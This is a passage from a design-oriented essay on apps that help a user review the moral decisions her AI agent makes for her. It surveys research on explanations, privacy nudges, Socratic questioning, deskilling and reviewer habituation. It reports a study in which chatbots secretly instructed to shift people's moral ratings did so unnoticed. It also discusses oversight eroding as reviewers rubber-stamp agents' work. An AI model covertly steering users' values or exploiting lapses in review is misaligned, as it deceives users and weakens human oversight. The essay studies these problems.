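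### Whether people care about the reasons

A builder might wonder whether the "why" line is worth the space. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its verdict. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. A participant who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen these replies:

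- Go to the party, because being there shows your friend that you care. This adviser shared both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it.
- Go to the party, because it will show that you are competent and improve your reputation. This one shared only the decision.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. This one shared only the reasons.

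Participants chose the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time when picking whom they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people care more about reasons than about verdicts. The first two advisers gave the same verdict for different reasons, and people chose them about equally often (a gap of 1.9 percentage points, p=0.54). Park and colleagues therefore found no sign that the reasons made a difference when the verdict already suited people's values.

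The "stay at home" adviser was also the only one to recommend the other option. Some people may have picked it because they wanted to hear the opposing case. Park and colleagues suggest something like this, but they had no adviser that differed from participants in both its recommendation and its reasons, so they couldn't tell whether people liked the shared reasons or the disagreement. Other participants may have wanted to stay at home. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured, and didn't ask what the person would do.

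If Ruth is glad to have the evening free, she may not care why the agent refused. This is a problem for a review app, because she could tap "confirm" without noticing a reason she would be ashamed of. The agent might have turned her cousin down because the cousin couldn't help Ruth's career.

Participants then considered new tasks, such as dealing with a conflict or dividing up a charity donation, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred the dissenting adviser, or clearly favored either of the others. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that Ruth could agree with her agent's reasons and still not want it to answer her family.

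Reasons can also make people more lenient. In *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, a draft paper on phone permissions, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) found that people refused 13.5% of apps' requests for data when their phone showed a likely purpose, compared with 20.0% when it didn't. They refused 25% of requests for targeted advertising but 10% of those for social networking. The phones could show a purpose for only some apps, and those apps may have differed in other ways. Even so, a builder should expect Ruth to approve some decisions with less thought when she sees a plausible reason.

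### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Feng and colleagues warn that visible reasoning helps users only if it matches the agent's internal processes. Khan and colleagues describe SpotMe's panel as an account written for users, not a trace of the model's reasoning.

A false reason will mislead Ruth when she tries to fix the problem. Suppose the agent really declined because it treats messages from that address as unimportant. Ruth would rewrite the weeknight rule, and the agent would still decline the cousin's next invitation, even if it were for a Saturday.

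One safeguard is to separate what the software logged from what the model wrote. The log can show that the agent looked up the weeknight rule just before it replied, and the entry can label anything further as the agent's own explanation. Liu and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of permissions, using software that analysed each app's code to identify its likely purpose rather than relying on the developer's word.

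The app can also check the stated reason by rerunning the decision with one detail changed, without sending anything. If the agent also declines when the dinner is on a Saturday, the refusal didn't depend on the weeknight rule, and the "why" line is at best incomplete. The app should repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

### A permission manager and eight days of messages

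The closest field tests of the whole idea are about ten years old and concern phone permissions, the settings that control which apps can read someone's location, contacts or calendar. On Android phones at the time, people had to accept an app's requests before they could install it, so they had seldom considered the permissions one by one.

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a study of 23 people using their own phones in the summer of 2014. After a week of baseline measurement, participants got a permission manager that listed what each app had accessed and let them block that access. A week later, they also began to get one message a day, for eight days, about how often apps had taken a particular kind of data. The message in the title referred to 5,398 uses of one person's location in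 14 days, according to the university's own report, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy* (Spice, 2015).

| | Manager only, 7 days | Manager and daily messages, 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| Times people reviewed their permissions | 51 | 69 |
| People who reviewed at least once | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| People who restricted an app | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Permissions they restricted | 272 | 122 |

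Reviewing had almost stopped before the messages began. Nine people opened the manager on the third day they had it, then three, four, five and one on the next four days. Over the eight days of messages, 53 of the 69 reviews came from someone tapping on a message. Five of the 16 people who restricted an app in those eight days hadn't restricted anything in the week before. Almuhimedi and colleagues had no comparison group that kept the manager without getting messages, but reviewing had fallen so low that the messages probably caused most of the increase.

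People responded less strongly to individual messages. They opened their settings after 42% of the 125 messages, chose to keep sharing after 25% and ignored the other 33%. Only 17 messages led someone to restrict an app within ten minutes. Those restrictions came from 14 of the 23 participants, or 61%, although the paper's abstract gives 58%.

Interest was fading within the eight days. The messages covered each kind of data once, then again four days later. Participants opened their settings after 23 of the 41 first messages, but after only 11 of the 41 repeats.

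The interviews show that people sometimes respond to a message just to get rid of it. One woman had chosen "keep sharing" because she was at work and wanted the message to go away, and said she would definitely have changed the setting if she'd had time. Another participant was out running when a message covered the running app, and dismissed it at once. If Ruth can only choose "confirm" or "change", the builder will count some of the taps she makes when she's busy as moral agreement. A "not now" button would keep those taps out of the figures.

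The study also suggests how much to show at first. Participants could open a longer list of which apps had taken the data, and did so for 26 of the 125 messages. But they had opened the list first for 8 of the 17 messages that led to a restriction. The list may have persuaded them, or they may have already meant to change something and wanted the details. Either way, Ruth's record could first show the cousin's message and the agent's action, and keep the other lines one tap away.

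The option to act should be on the same screen as the report of the decision. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 15-second delay between privacy information and the related choice could cancel the information's effect.

### How much of this applies to moral decisions

The people who responded to the messages were mostly uncomfortable with apps taking their data, but hadn't known how much the apps took. All eight people interviewed said the numbers had caught their attention. One deleted a weather app after learning that it had checked his location thousands of times in a few days.

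A number might affect Ruth in the same way. She probably doesn't know that the agent has declined 31 invitations since March, and she may care as soon as she finds out. But the count doesn't show whether the agent was wrong to refuse this particular dinner, and she may have to consider that without a surprising fact to prompt her.

Blocking an app is also much easier than putting right a refusal. Ruth would have to write to her cousin, explain that she hadn't seen the invitation and perhaps admit that software had answered it. So the share of moral review app users who would act is probably lower than the 70% of participants who restricted something during the eight days of messages.

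Almuhimedi and colleagues counted changes to settings and didn't test whether anyone got better at judging apps. About two-thirds of the restrictions people made after a message concerned a different kind of data from the one it mentioned, which is a faint sign that the messages had a wider effect. But the researchers think this may be because the permission manager showed all of an app's permissions on one screen.

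### Later tests of the messages

Liu and colleagues repeated the two steps with 84 people, who had a permission manager for one week and also got daily messages the next. This time only 12% to 25% of messages led to a review, depending on the kind of data. That is surprising because these participants were unusually concerned about privacy and had all modified their phones to get deeper control of them. One possible explanation is that the new manager already showed how often apps took data and why, so the messages added less information.

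*Helping Smartphone Users Manage their Privacy through Nudges* (Almuhimedi, 2017), a doctoral dissertation, supports that explanation. All three of its user studies found that messages got people to review their settings. In the third, people responded less as the messages repeated, but were more likely to respond to a repeated message if it contained something new, such as an app that earlier messages hadn't mentioned. Ruth would probably be less likely to respond to a second notification about "3 declined invitations" than to one that mentioned a friend she hadn't known she was refusing.

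These studies come from overlapping teams at one university, so they are weaker confirmation than a test by an unconnected group would be.

### Two readings of a low rate of change

The 2015 participants chose their own settings, whereas Ruth's agent decides first. The assistant that Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) tested in *Follow My Recommendations* is closer to Ruth's agent. It asked people a few questions, matched them with users who had similar preferences and recommended settings for their apps. Spice (2016) reported for the university, in *It's Automatic*, that 49 of the 72 participants used the assistant. They adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. Daily messages then encouraged them to review their settings. They engaged substantially with the messages but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

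Norman Sadeh, one of the researchers, took the low figure as a sign that the assistant had identified its users' preferences well. Other results are consistent with this. People had refused about a fifth of the recommendations, so they weren't agreeing to everything. In the draft version of the study, which had 51 participants and very similar results, they also changed settings that the recommendations hadn't covered, so they were evidently paying attention to the messages. People who had used the assistant were also more comfortable with their settings than those who hadn't.

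People may instead have accepted the recommendations without examining them and then considered the matter closed. The draft describes an option to apply several settings at once, which would have let people adopt them without considering each one. People who changed only the settings that the assistant hadn't dealt with may have assumed that it had taken care of the rest. Their comfort fits this explanation too, since trusting an adviser is comfortable even when the advice is bad.

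Whether users examine the agent's decisions before keeping them matters a great deal for moral skill, because those who don't are getting no practice. It may not matter much for phone settings if the recommendations are good.

The 5.1% can't settle the question, because it combines two unknown quantities. If people change only the settings that are wrong for them, then:

share changed = share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people catch

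A 5.1% correction rate could mean that 5.1% of the settings were wrong and people caught them all, or that about 25% were wrong and people caught only one in five, leaving most of the mistakes in place.

To measure how often people catch mistakes, researchers could plant some. In Ruth's app, they could add a few invented decisions that clearly go against her instructions, make sure that nothing reaches a real person, and tell her about them afterwards. If she caught 4 out of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%, so a builder would have to combine results from many users to learn much. The planted mistakes would also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because obvious ones, such as the agent insulting the cousin, would make Ruth look more attentive than she is.

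Random assignment would avoid the need to plant mistakes. When the assistant has no strong basis for either setting, it could recommend "allow" to a random half of its users and "block" to the other half. If both halves mostly keep what the assistant recommended, they are following it, because the two groups' own preferences can't have differed that much on average.

Researchers could also ask people what they would choose before showing them any recommendation, and compare the answers with what they later accept. If Ruth would have gone to the dinner but confirms the refusal on Sunday, either the agent's reason persuaded her or she deferred to the agent. To help tell which, the researchers could hide the entry and ask her to defend the refusal in her own words.

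## Asking for review in a way that exercises judgement

Suppose the colleague sends Ruth a second draft report and asks for her opinion by noon. She hasn't opened it. This time the agent writes "Reads well, nice work" but holds the reply until she has answered a prompt. If the prompt shows her that reply above a "send" button, she only has to judge whether it is good enough. It probably is, in the sense that nobody would complain. But she hasn't asked herself what the colleague needs, or thought of other replies, such as telling the colleague she will read the draft on Thursday.

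This is Vallor's worry about supervisors, who get practice at vetoing decisions but not at making them. Research on learning gives it some support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people do better later if they produce or retrieve an answer themselves than if they read one. Those findings are mostly about memory, and Ruth doesn't need to remember a verdict on one draft. Still, it would be surprising if tapping "send" trained tact and honesty when reading a worked answer does so little for recall.

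### Four prompts for one reply

The table shows four ways the app could ask about the reply. The times are guesses.

| Prompt | What Ruth might see | What she practises | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | "Reply to your colleague: 'Reads well, nice work.' Send / Don't send" | Spotting a reply that is plainly wrong | A few seconds | Any polite reply looks fine, so she approves by habit |
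| Judge first | "Your colleague would like your opinion of his draft by noon. What do you want to tell him?" The agent's reply appears after she answers. | Noticing what matters, thinking of options and choosing one | A minute or two | She guesses what the agent would say, or types anything to get to the next screen |
| Questions about reasons | "What will he use your opinion for?" | Connecting her verdict to her reasons | Several minutes | The questions hint at an answer, or she learns which reasons satisfy the app |
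| Feedback on delegating | "The agent wrote your opinion of this draft, and you haven't opened the file." | Noticing how she has been working and deciding whether to go on | Half a minute | She feels scolded, or shrugs |

Approve-or-reject prompts bias people towards approving. Tapping "Send" finishes the task, but if Ruth taps "Don't send" she still has to write a reply, so when she's busy she has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the reply itself. Builders could partly fix this by having the app offer other replies beside the agent's, each one tap away. Ruth would still be choosing from a list that somebody else drew up, so the prompt is better suited to overseeing the agent than to practising her own judgement.

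### Deciding before the agent's answer appears

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that get people to think before they rely on AI, such as making them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such features reduced overreliance on AI advice. Relying less on bad advice improves oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone's own judgement improved.

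How much Ruth practises depends on what the prompt leaves for her to do. The prompt in the table doesn't mention that she hasn't opened the file, because she ought to think of that herself. If the app added "he may be about to send it to his manager", her answer to this message would improve, but she would lose the part of the exercise she most needs.

The builder then has to decide what the app does when the user's answer differs from the agent's. If it simply reveals the agent's reply, the user may assume that reply is correct and switch. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a procedure that guards against this. Participants read aloud two classic dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and rated on a six-point scale whether the sacrifice was appropriate. They then read an AI-generated argument against their answer. The researchers explained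 that they had prepared counterarguments to both positions, and that the AI had not found anyone's judgement incorrect.

Ruth's app could use this approach. If she wants to send the compliment, it shows her the case for admitting that she hasn't read the draft, and vice versa. Since she gets an objection either way, she can't tell from getting one whether she was right, so she has to consider the reasons behind it. But after twenty such exchanges, she may conclude that there is always some case for the other side and stop caring which she picks.

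### Telling someone and getting them to look

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) make the philosophical case for preferring some prompts to others in *Rage against the authority machines*. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone else. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she believes it because she trusts him. Or he can point at the window, and she turns round and sees the rain. She learns the same thing either way, but in the first case she defers to him as an authority, while in the second, which they call inspiration, he only gets her to look for herself.

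For rain the difference hardly matters. Landes and colleagues give three reasons why it matters for morality:

- Someone who understands why an act is wrong can recognise the same wrong in a new situation, but someone who has only heard that it is wrong may not.
- People owe it to their community to use their own moral sense, because a community in which everyone defers can't catch its authorities' mistakes.
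- Virtue takes practice, and living on other people's verdicts is like "skipping leg day at the gym".

An authority machine gives users verdicts to follow, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think about. Either can use questions or statements. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but it implies that the user should order the pizza. "Why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" leaves the choice more open. A flat claim can also inspire if the user treats it as something to argue with. So Ruth's app would be an authority machine if it asked, "Are you sure you want to praise a draft you haven't read?"

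By this classification, Ruth's agent is currently a mild kind of authority machine, which Landes and colleagues call auxiliary, because it works from values and rules that she supplied. They warn that people who have set up such a system may feel that their moral work is done. In March, Ruth thought about her weeknights, and she has relied on her conclusions since then.

### Socratic advisers

Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic adviser, as proposed by the philosophers Lara and Deckers. It would question users about their reasoning without recommending an action. It could also supply relevant facts, ask what users mean by a word, point out contradictions and likely biases, and suggest ways to carry out a decision once they had made it.

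Suppose Ruth answers that she wants to send the compliment because it's supportive. The app might ask what she means by "supportive", and whether the compliment would support her colleague if his manager then found the mistakes. It might also remind her that she was annoyed last spring when a friend praised her proposal without reading it. She could reasonably reply that the cases differ because her colleague only wants some encouragement before a holiday. Working out whether that is true would exercise her judgement.

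Landes and colleagues describe a practical difficulty with this prompt. In their example, Sonja and Rahij have a running joke of telling each other that the statistics in a new paper are wrong, so when Rahij asks whether she ran the right tests, she laughs and forgets it. But she goes back and checks when Billy, who knows statistics, asks the same question. People need to trust an adviser enough to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they wait for it to give them the answer. If an app asked "Have you considered how he'd feel?" about every message, people would soon stop taking the question seriously.

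The case for Socratic advisers is an argument without measurements, and it has two gaps. First, Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as better motives, but Ruth could reason impeccably about honesty and still send the compliment because it's nearly noon. Second, by the time the app asks her about the draft, it has already shown her that there is something to ask about, so questions about reasons can train her to judge moral issues but do little to train her to notice them. Judge-first prompts train noticing better, provided that some of the messages they present raise no moral issue.

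### Values that move, and advice that suits

Psychologists have objected that designers of moral advisers misjudge how people will respond. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), including Vallor, direct this objection at systems that work from a user's declared values. They argue that people partly construct their values in each situation, rather than having a fixed set that software can read, and that what people care about changes with how a question is framed or what has just happened to them. They regard this flexibility as a useful response to new situations, not a fault for machines to correct.

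If that is right, a builder should be careful when Ruth disagrees with her agent. On Tuesday morning, with a deadline of her own, she may think a kind word is enough, then decide on Sunday evening that it was cowardly. The Sunday answer isn't necessarily truer, and an app that treats it as a correction to her settings will give the agent rules that she would reject by Tuesday. The app could instead store both answers and show her that they differ.

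Liu and colleagues' second point is that people tend to accept advice that fits their existing views and find fault with the rest. An adviser that learned from those reactions could end up offering "self-reinforcing cheerleading". They borrow a case from Sartre, in which a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother decides to consult a priest. He has more or less chosen the advice by choosing that priest. A review app that let Ruth choose between a "gentle" and a "challenging" questioner would give her the same option.

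They suggest that a Socratic assistant, which trains people to decide through critical dialogue, might teach virtue better than an adviser that tells them what to do. But people can still accept whatever suits them. Ruth's replies to the assistant's questions are also moral judgements, made with the same haste and self-interest as the ones it asks about. She can answer "Why?" with whatever makes the compliment look generous, and a fluent language model will help her word it well.

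### Evidence on reasons and questions

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but changed their answers about equally for both. In the last study, a chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. *Justification optional*, a vignette experiment with 1,269 people, also found that they accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it gave reasons.

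The first of these interprets its result as a loose kind of deference, in which people follow advice that seems good enough. But the reasons in an everyday dilemma are often obvious, and a bare recommendation to pick up the litter may be enough to bring them to mind. That would be inspiration in the sense of the rain example. Giving participants a new case that depended on the same reason would help distinguish the two explanations.

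Either way, a builder shouldn't expect much from adding good reasons to the agent's reply. The evidence for asking Ruth for her own reasons is more encouraging, though less direct. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which AI explanations framed as questions improved people's logical discernment more than explanations that told them why.

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on Socratic dialogue, is closer to the proposal. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on contested US policy issues, including abortion and gun regulation, in which an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position. On gun rules related to mental health, this moderated extreme views more than reflective writing did, and more than an AI that helped people manage their emotions or correct their grammar. But more moderate views don't necessarily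 show better judgement, since someone with a strong view and good reasons for it may have had no cause to move. Moderation is also no measure of judgement in Ruth's case, where the question is whether she has read her colleague's draft.

Conversation can also sway people without their noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift the rating, and four with one that avoided morality. Among the 47 who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of the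 cases discussed with the other chatbot didn't change significantly. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware of the influence.

That inference is shaky, since someone can notice a push and still like whoever is pushing. The instructions also always pointed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. And because the comparison chats weren't about morality, the experiment can't show whether neutral questions would have shifted anyone's ratings. It still gives builders a reason to check whether an app's questions consistently lean one way. If Ruth's app asks about honesty whenever she is kind, but never about kindness when she is blunt, its questions favour honesty over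 kindness, and after a few months she may do the same.

### Feedback on how much one hands over

The best experiment on any of the four prompts used fraction problems. In August 2026, Maier and colleagues recruited adults in the UK and analysed results from 704 of them. Everyone reviewed the rules of fraction arithmetic, worked through ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each. They then took a six-question test without help. About a fifth, chosen at random, practised alone. The others had a chat assistant beside each practice problem. It explained the method by default and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it.

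Some of those with the assistant also saw a short note after each problem, headed "Your AI use on Problem" and the problem's number. A language model wrote the note from the participant's own record, in three parts:

1. "How you used the assistant" described what the person had asked for and whether they had tried anything first.
2. "What that meant for your practice" pointed out which part of the work they had done themselves. If they had asked for the full solution, it might explain that their practice had been in reading the method, not in using it.
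3. "Something to notice" raised a point that only they could judge, along the lines of "could you have named the first step yourself?"

Below this, a bar showed where the problem fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". The researchers told the model not to praise, blame, give advice, mention numbers or repeat itself. If the notes had included advice to use the assistant less, people might have followed it to please the researchers, and the trial would then have measured obedience.

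Other participants had a points scheme. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the answer. Another group had both the notes and the scheme.

| Practice condition | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
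| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and notes | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, notes and points scheme | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that got notes with the two that had the assistant but no notes. In the groups with notes, the odds of asking for a full answer were 0.47 times as high, and the odds of getting a test question right were 1.51 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person with an even chance of getting a question right would go up to about 60%. The average gain was smaller because many people were nearly certain to succeed or to fail. It was 5.3 percentage points, or about a third of a question on a six-question test.

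The gain is also uncertain. The researchers had announced in advance that they would test only for an improvement, which makes the significance threshold easier to pass. The 95% confidence interval for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes the possibility of no effect. The fall in requests for answers is better supported. In a simpler analysis of each person's average, it was 5.1 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 9.0.

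The notes hardly changed how many people asked for a full answer at least once (38%, against 39% with the assistant alone). But people who had just asked for an answer were less likely to ask again on the next problem, doing so 56% of the time with notes and 70% without. If Ruth responds similarly, a note right after she has let the agent speak for her may help more than a monthly total.

The points scheme didn't significantly affect either outcome, but it made people use the assistant less overall, perhaps including for help that teaches something. The points weren't worth any money, so a real reward might work differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of giving Ruth badges for answering her own messages.

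### How far the fractions result carries over

The trial found no clear loss of skill, although the paper's title describes a design against deskilling. People who practised with the assistant but without the notes scored 3 points lower than those who practised without an assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also had the notes scored about the same as those who had never had an assistant. Maier and colleagues suspect that their assistant did little harm because people had to ask outright for an answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. The agent that writes Ruth's son's apologies could likewise write the whole message only when he tells it to.

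Ruth's case differs in subject, but it matters more that the participants made a request each time, so the note could describe a choice they had just made. Ruth's agent acts on standing instructions, and on most days she asks it for nothing. A note about her delegating therefore has to count things she didn't do, such as opening a draft. She also wants the reply sent, whereas the participants knew a test was coming. The test came minutes after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted until the following week.

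It's also unclear why the notes worked. They were supposed to help people judge their own understanding, but people who got them were no better at predicting their scores. Perhaps people disliked reading about themselves asking for answers.

Adapted for the colleague's draft, a note that keeps to the tested rules might read:

> The agent wrote the opinion a colleague asked you for, and you sent it without opening his draft. You judged whether the reply was polite but left the agent to decide what your colleague needed to hear. Did you have a view of your own before you saw the reply?

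A builder who copies the example in the paper's recommendations will get a different kind of note from those in the trial. In the example, an assistant tells a student that it has just solved a fifth calculus problem for them that week and asks if they want to try a few themselves. The trial's rules didn't allow notes to include either the count or the invitation. Including them may work as well or better, but the experiment didn't test that.

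### Describing conduct, not character

One of those rules is especially important in a moral app: the notes were allowed to describe what people did but not what they were like. In the researchers' example, a note could say "You asked for the full solution on four of the last five", which is a record, but not "You tend to give up quickly", which is a claim about the person.

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when software makes the second kind of claim about people's morals. Participants decided whether a donor kidney should go to a patient who would live longer with it or to one who had more children to support. Chan and colleagues told some participants that an AI had assessed them as caring more about life expectancy, and others that it had assessed them as caring more about dependants. They had assigned these assessments at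 random.

In the second and third of their three studies, which had 322 and 369 participants, the assessment came before the choices. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer.

| What participants heard | Study 2: from AI | Study 2: from AI, then asked if they agreed | Study 3: from AI | Study 3: from "expert psychologists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
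| "You care more about life expectancy" | 56% | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| "You care more about dependants" | 40% | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| No assessment | 45% | – | 40% | – |

Chan and colleagues conclude that a random assessment can influence moral choices, but their evidence about AI is weak. The two 56% figures narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p=0.056 and 0.057), and no other AI group came as close. Only the psychologists' verdict on life expectancy clearly shifted people's choices.

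Asking people whether they agreed with the life-expectancy assessment made no difference to how often, on average, they favoured the longer-lived patient. With the other assessment, people who were asked favoured that patient 49% of the time, compared with 40% for those who weren't asked, though neither figure differed significantly from the 45% among people who received no assessment. Within the group that was asked, those who rejected the assessment favoured the longer-lived patient 81% of the time, and those who accepted it did so 34% of the time. Those who rejected it may have been reacting against a label that felt wrong, or they may equally have already cared more about life expectancy, said so, and chosen accordingly. Chan and colleagues urge caution about this comparison.

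Their first study is more suggestive for a review app. In it, 91 people made ten choices, heard the assessment, then made the same choices again, and the assessment had virtually no effect. Chan and colleagues think that people may have settled on a rule during the first round, which made them harder to sway. The choices in that study were also simpler, so the order may not explain the result. Still, the result is some reason to have Ruth judge before the app tells her anything about herself, and to leave out lines like "you value harmony at work", which she might start living up to.

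### Ten minutes on a Sunday

If Ruth sets aside ten minutes a week, three judge-first prompts could take about six of them. The app might follow one of the prompts with three minutes of questions about her reasons. A case where her answer differs from the agent's would work best, because she would have a difference to explain. A note on how she had been delegating would come last, so that it didn't influence her answers. The app would keep approve-or-reject for weekdays, when a reply has to go out by noon, and wouldn't count those taps as practice.

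## Keeping review going over months and years

Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes on the decision record every Sunday in January and misses a week in February. By April she may have stopped opening it, or she may scroll straight to the bottom, or she may read every entry but give each one the same answer. In all three cases she gives no real thought to her cousin's next invitation, but the app's data is different in each.

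| What happens | What the app's data show | What else could produce the same data |
|---|---|---|
| She stops opening the record | Fewer sessions, then none | She now answers her own messages, so there is little to review |
| She opens it but no longer reads | Sessions continue, but she taps "confirm" within a second or two | The entries are short and she already knows the cases |
| She reads but no longer thinks | Normal reading times, but her own answers get shorter, repeat earlier ones and match the agent's more often | The agent has learned what she wants |

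The last of these is the hardest to detect, and an app that only offers "confirm" and "change" can't detect it. To detect it, the builder needs some answers that Ruth gave before she saw the agent's.

### When people stop opening the record

Most apps lose their users quickly. Baumel and colleagues (2019) examined actual use of 93 mental health apps and found that, for the typical app, about 3% of users still opened it after 30 days. Many of those people had probably installed a free app on a whim, so the figure may be too low for users like Ruth, whose agent makes decisions for her every day.

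Dynamic consent is a closer comparison. It lets people who have given samples or data to medical research later change online how researchers may use them. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people who joined an Australian genetic screening project between 2019 and 2022. Nearly all enrolled through a website with an optional page of ten questions about future research. They could change their answers as often as they liked.

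Of the 17,994 people who used the website, 12,697 (71%) never opened the page. Another 1,216 opened it and left without choosing anything. Only 272 of the 4,081 who answered (6.7%) changed an answer. They made 1,766 changes, but 61% came within an hour of their first answers, presumably in the same sitting, and only 188 came after the first year. An Italian health study with 13,393 participants has offered dynamic consent since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) also reports that few people changed their choices, although participants valued being able to.

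Low use may reflect settled choices rather than neglect. Someone who was happy for universities to use her blood sample in 2020 was probably still happy in 2022, whereas Ruth's record contains new decisions every week. But people get no practice from an option they never use, even if they value it. *Evaluation of CTRL*, a study of the software that the Australian website was developed from, found no sign that users differed from non-users in knowledge, trust or regret, though it had too little data for a firm conclusion.

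Where the questions appeared seems to have mattered a great deal. On the website, 23% of people answered at least one of the optional questions. Another 86 people enrolled through a system that took them through every page in turn, and 75 of them (87%) answered at least one. Most of the 86 had switched systems because of a technical problem, so they weren't a random sample, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. That is another reason to ask Ruth in the chat she already uses.

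People can also leave by switching review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper explains that an agent that asks can send hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how common it is to switch review off. The software practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also described giving up on reviewing what their agents had done, but they still wanted a lasting record of it. Ruth might also want to keep a record, even if she never reads it.

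### When they open it and don't read

The best evidence on reading comes from security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install three apps every weekday for three weeks, from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to refuse any app whose list included one of four things, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had to pass a quiz on these four before they started. They saw about five screens a day, and more than a third included a forbidden item.

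The screen always looked the same for some students, while for the others its appearance kept changing, sometimes with an animation. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end of the three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% for the group with the unchanging screen and 76% for the group with the varied one.

Afterwards, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden items at about 6 out of 7. That suggests they had stopped reading the warnings, although some may have noticed that installing a forbidden app did them no harm. The figures may also overstate how well the warnings worked, because 32 of the 134 people who signed up dropped out in the first week, despite payment and two reminders a day.

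In a smaller experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked the eyes of 15 people as they viewed warnings on five consecutive days. People looked at fewer points on the screen each time they saw a warning again. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

Ruth's response to a review prompt will also depend on the other notifications on her phone. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. They attribute this to the resemblance between the two, not to tiredness. The fuller 2025 paper of the same name reports three experiments, two of them in the field, and finds that the problem is reduced when the two look different or people respond to them in different ways. Ruth could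 therefore ignore a Sunday prompt from the first week if it looks like a delivery notification.

A builder shouldn't treat every dismissal as inattention. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn about an allergy or a dangerous combination. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Some of those overrides were good decisions, for instance because the doctor had chosen the combination deliberately and was monitoring the patient. The number of overrides alone, like the number of Ruth's confirmations, can't show who was paying attention.

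### When they read it and don't think

Programmers who review code written by AI agents are in a position much like Ruth's. The agent has already done the work, and the programmer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 of these reviews, made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on public software projects.

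Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' work in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. When Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten stages, approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code fell on the same projects over roughly the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall. However, 28% of reviewers became less approving of the agents' work.

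Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing, well-founded trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve, so the two would go together even if everyone read just as carefully. The agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if the code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. Comment counts also can't distinguish people who read without thinking from people who skimmed.

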